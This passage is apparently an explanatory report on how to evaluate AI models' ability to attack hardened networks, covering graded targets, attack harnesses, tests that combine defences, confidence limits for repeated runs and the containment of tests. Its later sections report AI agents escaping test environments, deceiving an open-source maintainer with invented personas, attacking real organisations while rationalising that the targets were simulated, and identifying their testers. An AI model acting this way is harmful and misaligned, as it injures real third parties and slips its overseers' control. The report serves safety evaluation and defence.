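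The teams should start from the same machine as the models, with the same tools and information, and have no contact with the builders. One team isn't enough, because it may be unusually good or may happen to try the right route first. Milestones are useful when nobody finishes. Ghanem said in his 2025 talk that AISI can score progress through checkpoints and use automatic graders to summarise where agents get stuck.

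Another group of people should attack the network with a model's help. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. If people with little training did as well with a model as experts did alone, many more people could carry out such attacks, even if the model could not complete one by itself.

### Failure on a target that nobody can breach

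If a network has no usable flaw, every model will fail on it, so a failure is no evidence about the model. The nine scores of zero on the software library have this weakness, at least if Booz Allen's scoring was right, because they don't show which model came closest. A model's failure is much stronger evidence if people have succeeded under the same conditions.

Impossible tasks may also be dangerous. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI thought the agents may have become more "creative" because the task was nearly impossible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the same month were also looking for another way to pass a test that included tasks no model had solved.

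Graded targets solve the first problem and may reduce the second. The builders make several versions of the same network, from one that most attackers can breach to one that perhaps nobody can. The results below are invented.

| Version | Protection added to the previous version | Human teams that succeeded | Model runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (old software, ordinary settings) | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
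| 2 | Current updates | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | Separate networks and administrator accounts | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | Stricter firewalls, protection for passwords in memory | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | Only approved programs can run | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The model's failure on version 4 is informative because two human teams got in. We learn almost nothing from its failure on version 5 until somebody succeeds there. If the next model succeeds in three runs on version 4, the evaluator will have measured an improvement that versions 1 and 5 would not have shown.

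The US Department of Energy describes a similar method, called "limit discovery", for Stormbreaker, its system for testing AI models. The method involves making a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

Graded targets should also stay useful for longer. Infobae reports that after the Astra models solved Zero Energy at the first opportunity, AISI warned that models may overtake new ranges before their builders finish them. Builders with a harder version in reserve can switch to it immediately, although a large enough jump in ability could make all the versions too easy at once.

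### Starting positions, tools and help

Each version of the network needs several starting positions, such as outside the network, inside it without credentials, and inside it with an ordinary employee's account, because the starting position can affect how models rank. In Booz Allen's test, four models, including Claude Mythos, took full control of the company's domain, but only Mythos did so without a stolen employee credential. A test that always supplied the credential would have missed this difference.

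Tools can matter even more. For its main ranking, Booz Allen gave each model only a machine to issue commands from. Mythos scored 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools, keeps it on task and helps it recover from mistakes. With the harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web.

This comparison is limited because Mythos had no harness when it scored 80, and it might have pulled ahead again with one. Booz Allen also sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress that cheap software can make a weak model dangerous. But the finding is plausible, because a model that loses track of its plan after an hour will fail a long attack even if it could carry out each step. A model's score without a harness is therefore a poor estimate of what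 an organised attacker could do with it. The evaluator should test every model with both a basic set of tools and the best harness available.

The results need to list refusals separately. In Booz Allen's test, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version of the same model adapted for security work carried it out.

Tests should also vary the number of tokens the model can use. AISI said that GPT-5.6 Sol might solve Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. Runs with 100 million and 500 million tokens could show whether Sol was still making progress when it stopped or had already stalled.

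Evaluators should decide in advance how much human help the model gets. In one set of runs, the model gets no hints. In another, an expert gives one prepared hint whenever the model has made no progress for 10 million tokens. In a third, the expert works with the model freely. If the model fails all ten runs without hints but succeeds in eight of ten with a single hint, the evaluator has found the step that blocked it, and a developer might remove that obstacle in the next version.

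Five versions of the network, three starting positions, two sets of tools, two token limits and three levels of help give 180 combinations. Running each one ten times at $168 per run would cost about $302,000. But the evaluator doesn't have to test them all. If a model always succeeds from outside without help, there is little reason to give it an account and an expert. AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

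The evaluator has to set the stopping rule before the test starts, because continuing until the first success can make a weak model look strong.

### Logging shortcuts

Evaluators also have to check how each successful run reached the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, too many for a person to read in full. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

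The log should show whether each route defeated the protections in the profile, depended on a mistake in the network, or could exist only in a test, such as altering the grading program. If 9 of 12 successful runs relied on a router error, the evaluator should report all 12 successes, say that 9 used the error, and repeat the test with the router corrected. Discarding the 9 runs would be a mistake, because the model might have found another route if that one had been closed.

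Evaluators sometimes discover a mistake months after a test. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, asks whether an evaluator could then tell which customers' runs were affected. It recommends keeping records like those software companies keep when they change a live system, which list the version, the configuration and who approved the change. For a test against a hardened target, the record should also include every protection's settings on the day of the run.

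### Finding out which defence mattered

Graded targets show where a model starts to fail, but not why. In the invented example, the model failed after the builders had added both stricter firewalls and protection for passwords in memory. Either defense alone might have stopped the model, or it might have taken both.

To find out, the evaluator has to switch defences on and off in combination. Suppose a model knows two ways to take over a network. One uses passwords held in a server's memory and causes no alerts. The other requires hundreds of failed logins, which a security team would notice. The evaluator runs the model 20 times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

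| | No security team | Security team on watch |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for passwords in memory | 19 of 20 succeed | 17 of 20 succeed |
| Passwords in memory protected | 16 of 20 succeed | 3 of 20 succeed |

Protecting the passwords doesn't help much unless a team is also watching for attacks, because the model can keep guessing until it gets in. A team doesn't help much if the passwords are exposed, because the model logs in with them and attracts little attention. With both defences in place, the model has to guess, which is easier to notice, and the team usually stops the attack in time.

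The combined effect is much larger than the separate results suggest. The memory protection alone reduces the success rate from 95 to 80 per cent, and the team alone reduces it to 85 per cent. If each had the same proportional effect when combined with the other, the model would succeed about 72 per cent of the time, but it succeeds only 15 per cent.

An evaluator who tests one defence at a time would get this wrong even while describing the results correctly, and the mistake would depend on the starting point. If they added one defence to an unprotected network, they would conclude that neither defence matters much. If they removed one from a network that had both, the success rate would rise from 15 per cent to 80 or 85 per cent, and they would conclude that each is essential.

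Zero Energy lacked both kinds of defence, since Credential Guard was off and nobody was monitoring for attacks. If AISI adds only one of them and the Astra models still succeed, that would not show the defence is useless, because it might work well in combination with the other.

Each extra defence doubles the number of combinations, so five defences have 32. Running a carefully chosen half is enough to estimate the effect of each defence and each pair, provided that combining three or more defences adds little further effect. With five runs of each of the 16 chosen combinations, every defence would be on in 40 runs and off in 40. The 80 runs would cost about $13,400 in tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The staff would cost far more, because half of the runs would need a security team on watch.

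### What repeated runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, but its true success rate may be below 100 per cent. If a model has success rate p on each independent run, its chance of succeeding in all 12 is p¹², which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.78. A model with a lower success rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12, so the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is about 78 per cent. For ten failures in ten runs, solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the success rate of about 26 per cent.

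| Result on one target | One-sided 95 per cent limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 successes in 12 runs | Above about 78% |
| 11 successes in 11 runs | Above about 76% |
| 11 successes in 12 runs | Above about 66% |
| No successes in 10 runs | Below about 26% |
| No successes in 3 runs | Below about 63% |

The limits in the second and third rows show why evaluators need a rule for interrupted runs. AISI left out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run, which is reasonable because the cause had nothing to do with the model, but counting it as a failure would have lowered the limit from 76 to 66 per cent. An evaluator who decides whether to count interrupted runs after seeing the results could leave out the ones that don't support the conclusion they want.

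A few runs can tell two models apart when their success rates differ greatly. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted Zero Energy only twice and failed both times. If Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good, the chance that both failures in their 14 combined runs were Sol's would be 1 in 91. But two failures would be consistent with a success rate for Sol of up to about 78 per cent, so they would be little help in estimating how weak Sol is.

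All these limits apply to repeated runs on one target. Zero Energy had the same layout, accounts and router error in every run. If the router error was essential to the attack, the 12 successes count as only one observation of whether the model can take over networks.

To estimate how often a model would succeed against hardened networks in general, an evaluator needs to test it on many of them. If the model takes over one randomly chosen network, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it can breach more than 5 per cent of such networks. Ten successes out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74 per cent, and six out of ten would put it at about 30 per cent. To show that a model can breach more than 90 per cent, an evaluator would need 29 networks and no failures. Three runs on each of ten networks are therefore better than 30 runs on one.

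The networks should also come from different builders, because one firm may repeat the same mistake. Some tools can generate ranges automatically by combining ready-made parts, but Ghanem warned that these ranges tend to lack coherent clues leading from one machine to another. Twenty generated networks that share a faulty part may provide little more evidence than one.

Even ten excellent simulated networks would not be a random sample of real ones. The limit would describe networks like those the builders tend to make, and applying it to British companies would still require judging how similar their networks are.

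### Simulated ranges, commercial products and live systems

Simulated ranges are the best place for these experiments because the evaluator can restore the network after each run and change one protection at a time. Their main weakness is limited realism. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and might then take risks it would avoid on a real network. When AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

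Commercial products, such as the phones and databases Irregular used, have real protections that many organisations rely on. A success against the latest version matters to everyone who uses it. But the evaluator has to report any new flaw to the maker and keep the details secret until users have installed the fix. For this reason, Irregular describes GPT-6 Astra's discoveries only in general terms, so readers can't yet check how difficult the flaws were to find.

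Authorised tests of live systems include the settings, permissions and accumulated trade-offs of a working organisation. AISI came close to this when it spent two weeks testing a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The copy was separate from the live platform and held no real data, but AISI says the findings applied equally to the live version. Using a copy was a good compromise because a model could not disrupt AISI's researchers. However, with no ordinary users, the copy had less activity than the live platform, which may make an intruder easier to notice.

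AISI tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported suspected flaws. In the second, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information it should not have been able to read. In the third, a security researcher steered a model and approved each action before it ran.

Having the models read the source code produced the most reports that they rated high or critical. An experienced engineer then found that many of the flaws were less serious than the models claimed, or could not be exploited. Some were deliberate design choices, and protections elsewhere in the code already dealt with others. Checking the reports took so long that this method, the easiest to set up, became the most laborious. Judging the platform's hardness by the number of reported flaws would have made it seem much softer than it was.

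In both methods where a model attacked the platform, the model found the five-step route to other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The route is much stronger evidence of a weakness than a list of suspected flaws, because the models showed that the steps worked together.

AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for the exercise. Every model that AISI tried found something worth fixing, but AISI doesn't give success rates for each model, so the exercise can't be used to rank them. Having a person approve each action makes a live test much safer, but it also slows the model down, and any success is partly due to the person who chose which leads to follow.

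Owners also fix the flaws they find. British government teams used AI models to find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector systems and then patched them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The next model to attack those systems will face a harder target, so its results won't be comparable with those of earlier models. Live tests are therefore best used to check whether findings from simulated ranges also hold in real organisations.

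### Keeping the models inside the test

A model that can attack a hardened network can do serious harm if it gets out of the test. AISI's July 2026 test used seven models to compare an older range with a new one, and agents acted against real people during it, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could find and use their own tools, as an attacker would. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

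In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and agents in later runs found and used them. Apart from the danger, such reuse makes the statistics unreliable because the runs are no longer independent.

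AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, and its monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran. But clear instructions alone would not have been enough. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from an environment supplied by Irregular that should have been sealed. The models broke into three real organisations, even though their instructions said they had no internet access.

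Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the three models reacted differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic would have preferred it to stop sooner. The false statement about internet access probably made the first two outcomes more likely, because it gave the models a reason to treat everything they reached as part of the exercise.

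OpenAI had a similar incident in a test run by Irregular. According to SC Media, the name of a fictional target matched a real internet address. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into the real website, treating it as part of the simulation. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that the model used what OpenAI called a "basic security vulnerability", so the break-in is poor evidence that the model can attack hardened targets. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario.

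These incidents also give a little evidence about detection in real organisations. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact, two had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its testing.

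Turning off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, makes a test safer but less realistic. An evaluator can replace internet access with a local store of programs and documents. That store needs protection too, since the agents that reached Hugging Face had escaped through Artifactory, a store of this kind.

Government agencies have since published advice on containment. The Australian guide *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents temporary credentials that staff can cancel quickly, and practising emergency shutdowns. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises advice from three American agencies. They recommend that operators let agents contact only approved addresses and place canaries in the environment, which are markers that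 raise an alarm if an agent reaches something outside its permitted area. They also recommend a policy for shutting agents down if the monitoring fails.

Most of this advice would improve a test's measurements as well as its safety. The router error in Zero Energy let models too far into the target, and the error in Irregular's environment let them out of it, so the experts who certify a network should test its boundaries in both directions. If the test includes a security team, the staff who watch for escapes must work separately from that team, or they may alert it to an attack it would otherwise have missed. If those staff stop a run for safety reasons, the evaluator should record it as stopped, not as a failure by the model or a success for the security team.

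### How to read the possible outcomes

| Outcome | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds from outside in nearly every run, with every listed defence and a security team in place | It can carry out a complete attack on this network without being stopped in time | How many other hardened networks it could breach |
| It succeeds from inside but not from outside | The outer barrier stops this model under these conditions | How often attackers could get inside by other means, such as a stolen password |
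| It succeeds until a security team is on watch | Detection and response stop the methods it used | Whether it could learn to be quieter, and whether a slower team would also stop it |
| It succeeds only with a better harness or an expert's hints | The combination is dangerous, even if the model alone is not | How soon attackers could build the harness, or a new model could manage without the hints |
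| It succeeds only through an unintended error | It can find and use that kind of mistake | Whether it could breach the network as designed, and how common the mistake is |
| Two defences stop it together but not separately | Organisations with only one of them should not rely on it against this model | Whether other pairs work as well, and whether the model could find a third route |
| It fails where several human teams succeed | It lacks something that the task requires, at this budget and with these tools | Whether more tokens or better tools would be enough |
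| The model and all the human teams fail | The network resisted everyone who tried | Whether the model is weak, since the network may have no usable route |
| It breaches six of ten networks from different builders | It can breach a substantial share of networks like these, probably more than 30 per cent | Why the other four held, and how closely the ten resemble real companies |
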